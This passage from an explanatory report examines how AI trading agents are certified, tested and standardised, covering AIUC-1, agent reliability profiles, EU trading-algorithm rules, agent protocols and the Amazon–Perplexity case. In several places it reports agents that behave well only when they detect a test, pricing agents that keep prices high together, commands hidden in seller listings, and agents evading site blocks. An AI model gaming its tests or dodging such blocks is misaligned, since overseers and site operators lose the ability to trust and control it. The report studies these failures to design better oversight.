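AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to the agent itself. Trout and colleagues liken the difference to that between checking that a car has brakes and measuring its stopping distance. Of the four schemes they compared, only AIUC-1 requires minimum scores. For hallucinations, it requires safeguards such as filters that check answers against sources, and the agent must also pass third-party tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* reports that third parties must also test tool calls at least every three months.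 For our purchasing agent, that would include the call that places an order.

The paper discloses that three of its authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, is more sceptical. The scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

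AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money when an agent they insure fails. That is a fair point, but the incentive applies only to harm that leads to an insurance claim. If two sellers' agents keep prices high together, there may never be a claim.

Zeltser advises customers to ask which model version and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the supplier certified a purchasing agent with ten tools and the buyer's company added an eleventh, the certificate doesn't cover the agent the company uses in the marketplace.

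### A profile of one agent in one job

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose certifying each deployment separately. A deployment is a particular model with particular software, tools, permissions and surroundings. Its profile records a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. The draft is about banks, but a profile for the purchasing agent might look like this:

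| Part of the profile | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Handles the whole purchase, but an employee approves each order |
| Setting | Server hardware, on one marketplace |
| Permitted actions | Read listings, request quotes, prepare orders, place approved ones |
| Prohibited actions | Deal outside the marketplace, pass its credentials to another agent |
| Controls | $20,000 cap, list of approved addresses, log of every tool call |
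| Minimum results | No attempt at a prohibited action, no invented facts in an order |
| Valid for | One month, or until the model, tools or controls change |

If the company sends the same agent to buy office chairs, the profile no longer applies.

To produce a profile, the company first compiles the claim from its own documents and settings. This step can reveal problems, such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when its login lets it change records. The company then sets the minimum results, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, before it runs any tests. If it set them afterwards, it could choose whatever results the agent had achieved.

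The agent then attempts a range of tasks, each several times, including routine and difficult orders, requests just outside its job, failed tools, contradictory instructions and commands hidden in a seller's listing. The company reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. The measures include Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures, how often the agent attempted a prohibited action and how often the controls blocked it. An agent that gets 97% of its orders right but twice tries to deal outside the marketplace would have a good average, but it would fail a minimum requirement and get no profile.

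Human approval needs to be tested separately. Hsu and colleagues would measure how long employees take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. Testers would also include proposals with deliberate mistakes to see whether employees notice them, and would block those actions before they take effect. If an employee approves every order within two seconds, the profile has to list the agent as more autonomous than the company intended.

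A profile reaches Level 1 when the company has only described the agent, Level 2 when it has run the tests itself, and Level 3 when an independent assessor has run them. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest:

*L* = min(*L*_autonomy, *L*_setting, *L*_actions, *L*_controls).

A company therefore can't advertise Level 3 if an assessor has checked its spending cap but nobody has tested whether its employees read the orders they approve.

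The full record behind a profile includes the versions of the model and tools, the test scenarios, the thresholds, a log of each action and the assessor's report. Cryptographic fingerprints reveal later changes to these files. Each entry also lists its source, which can be a measurement, the settings, a document or a manager's statement. If an order is disputed, an arbitrator could check whether the agent that placed it was the one the company had tested.

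Hsu and colleagues report no trials yet, and they leave open how many runs a test needs and which measures best predict real incidents. The number of runs matters a great deal because, under the 3/*n* bound, the purchasing agent could attempt nothing prohibited in 300 independent runs and still have a true rate of almost one attempt per 100 orders. The profile specifies a company's claim about its agent much more precisely than it specifies how confident anyone should be in that claim.

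### How the EU regulates trading algorithms

Financial exchanges have let rival firms' programs trade on shared platforms for decades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out what an investment firm in the EU must do before and after it lets an algorithm trade. The firm remains responsible even if it bought the algorithm from someone else.

A firm must carry out conformance tests with an exchange when it joins, when the exchange materially changes its systems, and before deploying or materially updating an algorithm. The tests check that the algorithm works properly with the software that matches buyers and sellers, and that it processes the exchange's data correctly. They resemble the A2A tests, but they cover the exchange's actual rules for handling orders as well as a message format.

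The firm must also test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. The firm must run these tests away from the live market, in its own test environment or one provided by an exchange or a supplier. Before deploying the algorithm, the firm sets limits on how many products it can trade and how many exchanges it can use, and on the price, value and number of its orders.

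Other controls apply while the algorithm trades. The firm's software must block orders with abnormal prices or sizes. It must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member switches it back on. Alerts about unexpected trading must go off within five seconds. The firm needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange, so the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one.

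Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and controls and writes a report that senior managers must approve. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

Much of this would suit our marketplace. Its operator could require a conformance test before an agent's first order, low limits for new agents and a way to cancel everything an agent has pending. A kill switch would be less effective there than on an exchange, though. It could cancel an unfilled order or release reserved stock, but it couldn't recall a truck or withdraw a promise the agent made in conversation with a seller.

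### Whether the trading rules work

Such controls partly worked in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell sharply in the Nordic countries. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and no control rejected the whole order. UK regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

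That crash prompted a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

The UK kept the same rules when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms in 2025. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that many had improved their governance since 2018, but the FCA still found material weaknesses in testing procedures and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations (formal assurances of progress) from two firms.

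These reviews examined whether firms followed the rules, not how many crashes the rules prevented. Price and size limits probably stop many errors, since they stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order. But seven years after the rules took effect, regulators with the power to inspect and fine firms were still finding weak testing. Testing is likely to be at least as weak in a marketplace that relies on its members to test their own agents.

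The rules also leave gaps that matter more for agents. They require each firm to test its own algorithms, but not to test them together with its rivals' algorithms. Two pricing programs could each pass every test and still settle on high prices when they interact. The stress test is also based on past traffic. A seller whose agent has never received more than 60 requests an hour would test it with 120, but a price comparison site could later send it 500 buyers at once.

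Trading algorithms are easier to test than the purchasing agent because their orders consist of a few values, such as price and quantity, and software can check them all. The purchasing agent negotiates in ordinary language, and a price limit can't detect a misleading sentence.

### When a certificate goes out of date

The schemes differ widely in how long their results last. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, states that AIUC-1 certification lasts 12 months, provided the agent keeps passing its quarterly tests.

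| Scheme | How long a result lasts | Changes that call for new tests |
|---|---|---|
| A2A tests | No fixed period | Any change to the agent's software or the protocol version |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years, with annual checks | Mainly changes to the company's management of AI |
| AIUC-1 | 12 months | New tests every quarter in any case |
| Agent Reliability Profile | One month in the draft's examples | A new model, tool, permission or setting, or a weaker control |
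| EU trading rules | One year between self-assessments | A material change to the algorithm or the exchange's systems |

It isn't always clear when a change is large enough to call for new tests. ESMA advises firms to consider them when they alter an algorithm's decision rules, retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For agents, even a small adjustment can have a large effect, as deleting a single sentence did in the shared-memory experiment.

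Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on models from just three companies. Under a strict rule, if one of the three replaced its model, every affected certificate would lapse, and the marketplace might have to suspend most of its buyers and sellers on the same day. It would be better for the model's developer to keep the old version running for a few weeks while companies test the new one. The marketplace could also let untested agents continue with a lower spending limit.

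Companies can save some of the work by testing shared components once. Many banks have platforms on which their staff build agents, and Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile for each platform, which would establish, for instance, that no agent built there can move money. Every agent on the platform would inherit this guarantee, so assessors wouldn't have to check it for each one. But if a single agent moved money, all the profiles that relied on the guarantee would be void.

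None of the triggers in the table covers a change in the other side's agent. If the first seller replaces its model, the purchasing agent faces a different negotiator, and the buyer may never find out. The purchasing agent's certificate remains valid even though the test conditions no longer match the market.

### Agents tuned to pass

Developers who have seen a test can prepare an agent to pass it. This does no harm when the test covers message formats, because the aim is for the agent to return correct messages for every case on the list. But behavioural tests only sample what an agent might do, so an agent can learn to behave correctly in the tested cases and no others. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted to doing something similar on purpose. Software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

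Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. This makes it harder to prepare for specific questions, but an agent might still recognise that it is being tested, as some models do. They list how to keep a test trustworthy in that case as an open question.

*Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, calls for tests that change one condition at a time and examine how an agent succeeds, not just whether it does. The marketplace could give the purchasing agent the same two offers twice, reversing their order the second time. If the agent accepts the first offer both times, it isn't comparing prices, although it would have looked competent whenever the better offer came first.

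A company can also pass by retaking the test repeatedly. Suppose the marketplace requires 30 test orders without a failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If the company can take the test five times and show only the best result, the chance rises to about 70%. Fixing the minimum score in advance doesn't prevent this, so the marketplace should require companies to register each attempt before it starts and keep the failures on record.

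### Testing agents together

Even an honest, up-to-date certificate usually covers only one company's agent. The buyer can't borrow the sellers' agents for a test because the companies behind them keep the models and instructions private. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

The usual proposal is a shared test environment. Hsu and colleagues plan one in which an independent assessor would run agents from different banks through the same hidden scenarios, with the same tools and data. They leave it until the last of five phases and expect that it will probably be the most expensive and technically demanding part. The results would let a small bank compare agents without testing them all itself. But each agent could be tested separately, so the tests could miss failures that arise when agents interact.

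Some environments bring separately built programs together. Exchanges let firms connect their algorithms to test systems, but the public reviews by ESMA and the FCA cover the firms' own controls, not the results of joint tests. For agents, the test of old and new A2A software described earlier checked only whether the two sides could exchange messages. Microsoft's simulated market let agents trade, but one research team ran both sides.

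Our marketplace is well placed to build a joint environment because it already has the software and the members. It could open a copy of its site with pretend money and invite the companies to connect their agents. The companies could keep their models and instructions private, since the marketplace needs to see only messages, prices and orders. It could send in a hundred purchasing agents at once and count how many orders each seller rejects. It could also replace one seller's agent with a simple program and check whether prices fall.

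Such tests could never cover every combination. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and updating one agent can change the results for every group that includes it. The marketplace would have to focus on the agents that trade the most and those that run on the same model. Companies might also submit a better-behaved version of their agent for testing, or use the test to learn a rival's bargaining tactics. The marketplace could check for substituted versions by comparing how each agent behaves in the test and in real trade.

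The companies may object to the cost, and the agents may detect that the money isn't real. The marketplace could add a cheaper check by extending the trading rules' initial limits into a trial period. A new agent could start with orders of up to $500 and get a higher limit after a few hundred orders without a serious complaint. It would then trade with real counterparties while its orders were small enough to limit the losses from its mistakes. A dishonest company could behave well until its limit rose, so the marketplace would still need deposits and the power to lower the limit again.

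## Who writes the standards and why firms adopt them

A marketplace can set its own tests, trial periods and deposits, but a company whose agent buys on ten marketplaces would then have to meet ten sets of rules. Common standards would avoid this. Several organisations are writing them, but none can make firms adopt them. Whether firms follow a standard therefore depends mostly on what they gain from it, and they gain much more from sharing a message format than from limiting their agents' use of a busy website.

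### Who decides what

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open source software. At its launch in December 2025, it took over MCP from Anthropic, the agent program goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, a file format for instructing coding agents, from OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A followed in August 2026. Companies pay to join at one of three levels. The top level includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership fees fund the foundation's work, but each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

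The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wrote many of the standards beneath these protocols, including OAuth. Anyone can take part, and it decides by "rough consensus" instead of a vote. In July 2026 it held a session on whether to start a group for agent protocols. According to the minutes published by the IETF (2026), the chairs said such a group could refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them, but could not direct them. Engineers at Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei made the proposal. In their slides, also published by the IETF (2026), they suggest working out what is missing from the protocols that open source projects already use. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (2026) by Reddy, Sarker and Yao is one of the documents meant to guide this work. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which the IETF does not endorse.

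Two existing IETF groups work on narrower problems. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the AI Preferences group is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. The group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. The Web Bot Auth group is working on cryptographic signatures that let an automated visitor prove its identity.

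The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are mostly companies and universities, sets standards for the web. Patchwork's *Syncing on AI Standards* lists two of them as useful for agents: decentralised identifiers, which can give an agent an ID that works across platforms, and verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about an agent or its owner. National standards bodies vote on each ISO and IEC text. The ISO and IEC standards on AI management and connected devices, described earlier, don't specify how two companies' agents should deal with each other.

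NIST is a US government agency, but its standards work for agents is voluntary. In February 2026, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies; supporting open source protocols run by their communities; and advancing research on agent security and identity.

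| Body | Published by December 2026 | Draft or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP, with a new version in July; A2A 1.0 | On A2A's April roadmap: an interoperability specification, work on registries, more testing |
| IETF | General standards such as OAuth and robots.txt | AI preferences, signatures for automated visitors, a possible group on agent protocols |
| W3C | General standards for identifiers and credentials | Agent work in community groups, whose reports are not W3C standards |
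| ISO/IEC | Standards for AI management and for connected devices | Further AI standards |
| NIST | A concept paper on agent identity, ten practices for handling incidents | A taxonomy of attacks on agents, guidance on agent identity |

NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The practices cover incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits during training or evaluation, and they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term NIST now uses where it wrote "AI" in February.) In November, NIST (2026) opened its draft taxonomy for comment until 18 December. It has also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, including a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and colleagues. These documents may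 help a company run its agents more safely, but none is a protocol that two agents could use to trade.

### What a membership count measures

Announcements about these projects usually include a large number. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters in April. But according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026), a post on a personal blog, A2A already had more than 150 by July 2025. If so, the number hardly changed over the nine months when A2A released its first stable version and cloud companies built it into their products.

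Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, though the foundation's launch announcement lists 49. A company can join without building an agent, and most agents that advertise A2A apparently fail the compliance tests. The foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that having an open protocol is very different from having one that works with everything around it.

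Figures on use are somewhat better. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads, code changes and GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark for programmers) as of 19 November, and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most widely used. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has an interest in which protocols look successful. Downloads are also a poor measure of interoperability, since a company's build system may download the same package every night for an agent that has never exchanged a message with another firm's. A better measure would be how often independently built agents complete a task together, but none of these announcements reports that.

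### Choosing a message format

Suppose a buyer and a seller must each choose between two message formats, A and B. The first number in each cell below is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's, in arbitrary units.

| | Seller uses A | Seller uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms use A, either one's payoff would drop from 3 to 0 if it switched alone, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The common format lasts without inspectors or fines because a firm that departs from it mainly hurts itself.

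Both using B is stable too, although both firms would be better off with A. When a firm has many trading partners, its choice depends on how many of them use each format. If a share *q* uses A and the rest use B, A is worth 3*q* to the firm and B is worth 2(1 − *q*), so A is better only when *q* is above 0.4. If 70% of the firm's partners already use B, it gets 1.4 by using B and 0.9 by using A, so it stays with the worse format. It can avoid this by supporting both formats, but then it has to pay for two sets of software.

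Firms may also disagree about which format to use. Suppose the buyer designed A and the seller designed B. The buyer's payoff might be 3 and the seller's 2 if both use A, and the reverse if both use B. Each firm still prefers either common format to none, but it has a reason to hold out for its own.

### Holding back on a shared website

Suppose two firms' agents check prices on the same website. The site's operator asks each firm to send at most 60 requests a minute but does not enforce the limit.

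| | Firm 2 keeps to the limit | Firm 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm 1 breaks it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 keeps to the limit, Firm 1 can get fresher prices by breaking it, and gets 4 instead of 3. If Firm 2 breaks the limit, Firm 1 gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping to it. Firm 1 is better off breaking the limit either way, and so is Firm 2. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms break the limit, the site slows down or shuts agents out, and each firm gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had kept to the limit. Agreeing on the limit doesn't help, because the agreement doesn't change the payoffs.

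If the site catches a violation with probability *d*, a penalty of *F* lowers the average payoff from breaking the limit by *dF*. Without the penalty, a firm gains 1 by breaking the limit, whatever the other firm does, so both firms will comply if *dF* is greater than 1. A site that catches half of all violations needs a penalty above 2. If it can't tell who sent the requests, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough.

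Restraint can also hold without an outside authority if the firms expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, and each firm holds back until the other breaks the limit, then breaks it forever. A firm that always holds back can expect a total of 3/(1 − *δ*). One that breaks the limit now gets 4, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when *δ* is 1/3 or more. Two firms that share a website for years should easily meet that condition, but each has to notice when the other breaks the limit, which is much harder on a site with thousands of anonymous visitors.

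The two games suggest that firms will voluntarily follow standards for the form of messages and tool calls once enough other firms use them. Limits on request rates, rules about honest product descriptions and promises not to keep prices high will need someone to monitor compliance and penalise violations. Identity standards fall between these two groups. Firms gain from using the same kind of credential, but an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Firms are therefore likely to keep identifying their agents only where sites treat identified agents better than anonymous ones.

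### Where firms have converged

MCP and A2A fit the first prediction well. Within about a year of MCP's release, Anthropic's rivals had added support for it to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, although no regulator required any of this. Gradient Flow's *The Protocol Foundation* describes a network effect in which a rival protocol has to work with MCP once everyday tools depend on it.

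IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025 and sent engineers to A2A's steering committee. Microsoft and Amazon then added A2A to their platforms for building agents, although Google had designed it. By December 2026, Edwards judged that protocols for communication and tool access had largely converged on these two.

The game is only one possible explanation for why firms adopted MCP and A2A. Companies with huge numbers of customers backed both protocols and might have made almost any format popular. The two protocols also do different jobs, so firms never had to choose between them.

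The poor compliance of live A2A agents also fits the game. A firm benefits from matching a format only when it has partners to exchange messages with, and planned connections between companies' agents were still rare in mid-2026. Until it has partners, a firm can get publicity for supporting A2A and lose little if its software doesn't work. Firms would probably fix many of these faults if their agents exchanged more messages.

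### Discovery, identity and payments

Firms have not agreed on how agents should find each other. Agent Community, which maintains one of the competing protocols, found in April that none had won (*The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, 2026). Another, the ARD specification, appeared that summer. Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) lists several more, including Cisco's AGNTCY, and counts three different protocols abbreviated to ACP. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told her that organisations were engaged in a "land grab".

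Branscombe suggests that this is because whoever controls how services are found also influences which ones are easy to find. This is the version of the coordination game in which each firm holds out for its own format. A search service that ranks sellers could earn money from its position, whereas nobody earns much from the spelling of a status label such as "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The game still predicts that firms will settle on a few discovery protocols, because sellers won't want to publish a separate description for each of many protocols, but it doesn't predict when this will happen or whether the best protocol will win.

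Many ways of identifying agents are competing, and none has clearly won, according to Edwards. The most downloaded is Cloudflare's software for Web Bot Auth, which identifies the agent making a request but not whom it acts for or what that person authorised. A seller needs to know the last two before it can rely on an $18,400 order. Web Bot Auth may have spread faster than records of authority because a website can use it on its own to sort visitors, while a record of authority is useful only if the buyer, the seller and everyone between them can read it.

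Some developers would rather not identify their agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, describes a lawsuit between a retailer and a shopping agent's maker, which centred on the maker's decision not to identify the agent when it visited. The study also reports that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertising if the site is new to the network. An agent that identifies itself on such a page is turned away, so its developer has a good reason not to identify it.

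More than 60 organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), while OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe have their own Agentic Commerce Protocol. Some protocols are designed to work together. The commerce protocol UCP, for example, can use AP2's signed evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. But payments need more than a common format. The Agentic AI Foundation cites research from July 2026 that found 33 weaknesses in the protocols of three agent shopping platforms. Attacks worked whichever model ran the agent, because the platforms checked too little during payment. A shop that skips a signature check saves effort, and the customer may bear the loss. The foundation exists to promote voluntary standards, but it calls for conformance and security tests here, so it doesn't expect firms to get this right unchecked.

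### What crawlers do with robots.txt

Robots.txt, the honour-system file described earlier, is a long-running test of the second prediction. The IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. Every crawler's developer can read the format, so when a crawler ignores the file, the reason isn't a misunderstanding of the format.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the file on one busy website every two weeks. After a baseline period, its directives called for a 30-second wait between pages, then visits to only one section, then no visits at all. The table shows the share of each kind of bot's behaviour that complied. For the total ban, this is the share of requests that were for robots.txt itself, which bots may always read.

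| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Visit one section | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers (run by software, with no screen) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

On average, compliance fell as requests required bots to give up more, as the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. AI assistants were an exception, since they ignored the partial limit but obeyed the total ban. The figures for waiting probably overstate compliance, because they count bots that visited only once or were slow anyway as compliant. The study also identified bots by the names they gave, so it missed any that posed as ordinary visitors.

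*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) examined the software that AI search services use to fetch pages for their users. The researchers ran their own websites between September and November 2026 and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and neither did any fetcher the researchers could attribute to xAI. No service broke a ban, because the test sites allowed all visitors, but a fetcher that doesn't read robots.txt can't follow the restrictions a site puts there.

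OpenAI says that a person starts each of these fetches, so the rules for automatic crawling may not apply. This is partly reasonable, since a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. But Chen and colleagues also tested the "Retry-After" header, which applies to any kind of visitor. An overloaded server can send it to specify how long to wait before trying again, and none of the services waited. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests for each question, compared with one for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. When a page was missing or forbidden, xAI's sent between 4 and 14.

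Anthropic's use of robots.txt shows that a firm may limit its crawling even when it faces no penalty for taking more. It may value its reputation, which the simple table leaves out, more than the extra pages. But one firm's restraint does little to protect a website if other firms don't do the same. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare on the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared crawler names and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler.

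Signed identities could help a site enforce what it asks of agents. If honest agents sign their requests, the site can give them faster access than unsigned visitors and block a signed agent that breaks the limit. In the game, this raises *d* above zero. The site still has to do the blocking, and an agent can avoid signing by posing as a person.

### The case for letting industry lead

Supporters of industry-led standards point first to speed. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said at the foundation's launch that MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem the company's teams had. Within a year, it became the usual way to connect models to tools. An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, by which time today's agents will be out of date.

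Developers who run working code also find mistakes that a committee might miss. MCP's maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, after developers had run the protocol on real servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this version a break with the earlier standard, particularly for deployments spread over many servers. A body that had fixed the design by vote in 2024 would have found it harder to make such a change.

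*MCP vs A2A in 2026* finds a precedent in the early internet. ISO published a carefully designed set of network protocols, OSI, in the 1980s, and in 1988 the US government ordered its agencies to adopt it. They mostly went on using TCP/IP, which already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. An official standard that arrives late can fail even with a mandate behind it. (TCP/IP was hardly a triumph of private industry, though, since the US Defense Department paid for its development.)

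NIST expects companies to face fragmented, incompatible systems and to adopt agents more slowly without confidence that agents are reliable and work together. It wants industry to write the standards, with NIST helping. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025), by academic researchers, also favours a light touch. It argues that agents need only four shared building blocks (messaging, descriptions of how to interact, a way to keep track of state, and discovery) and that careful extensions of the existing web can supply them.

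### The case against relying on it

Critics worry about who controls the result. A neutral foundation owns MCP and A2A, which makes it harder for Anthropic or Google to change them for its own benefit. But open ownership of a protocol doesn't determine who runs the services built on it. ARD lets each search service rank sellers largely as it likes, so Branscombe's point about discovery applies even if the specification is free for anyone to use.

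Fast adoption can also lock firms into an early standard. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* observes that the winning protocol is the one that ships first and spreads before others can catch up, and is almost never the technically superior option. In the coordination game, 40% of a firm's partners must then adopt a better format before the firm has any reason to switch. Internet addresses have had the same problem. The IETF published a replacement for the old address format in the 1990s because the supply was running out, but much of the world's traffic still uses the old one. If the first agent protocols leave out something important, such as a record of who authorised an order, firms may spend years working around the gap.

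The most serious objection concerns people who aren't members of the foundation. Chen and colleagues point out that AI companies decide which of the web's rules their fetchers follow, while the costs fall on publishers and network operators who had no say. The foundation's 49 founding members included no consumer group and no association of small websites. Its members all gain from agreeing on how their agents exchange messages, but they have much weaker reasons to agree on limits that would protect a small seller's website from those agents.

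Open standards bodies only partly fix this. Small publishers can join an IETF mailing list, but few can spare an engineer to follow it for years, and the resulting standard would still be voluntary. A marketplace can penalise members that break its rules, but a site on the open web can only block agents it recognises unless it has a contract or law it can enforce.

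## What the law requires

Few laws mention AI agents, and even fewer cover interactions between different companies' agents. Courts and regulators mostly apply older rules on hacking, contracts and defective products, along with newer AI rules that apply to one system at a time. For example, a website that wants to enforce a ban on agents can use anti-hacking law or the terms its customers accepted, and Amazon has tried both.

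### Whether a platform may keep an agent out

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon says in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop entering the store covertly. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar Californian law.

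Amazon argues that a customer's permission isn't enough, because the store belongs to Amazon. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that customers may choose their own tools. It also said that login details stay on the customer's computer and never reach Perplexity's servers, and suggested that Amazon mainly wants to keep showing people adverts (Insurance Journal, 2025).

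In March 2026 the first judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she extended a principle from an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, under which a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if the platform's users consent to it.

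The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the CFAA. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called this conclusion legally and technically right. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

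The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says it mattered that the assistant worked through the customer's own computer. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its supplier's servers, as many business agents do. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the court didn't decide whether a developer could be liable under other laws, or whether a developer could ever control its agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a site. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

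MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. The case is now back in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes Amazon's next step, an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the terms they had agreed to.

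Relying on contract moves the legal risk from the agent's maker to its user. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if every site can ban agents in its terms, people could unknowingly break contracts whenever they send an agent to compare prices. But he adds that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that websites need some power to refuse visitors, at least to fend off attacks.

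The marketplace is safe for our buyer because its terms allow agents, but a seller's own website is riskier. If the site bans agents and the purchasing agent logs in anyway, the seller probably can't use the CFAA against the agent's maker in the western states, at least when the agent runs on the buyer's computer. The seller could still sue the buyer for breach of contract. Pages that anyone can read without logging in are safer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts an earlier case in which the same appeals court held that copying public data isn't unauthorised access.

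### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't define "agent". ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers agents covered because they can qualify as "AI systems". The Commission's guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

The Act divides duties among three roles:

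| Role | In the marketplace example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the purchasing agent's model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, and summarise its training data. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. |
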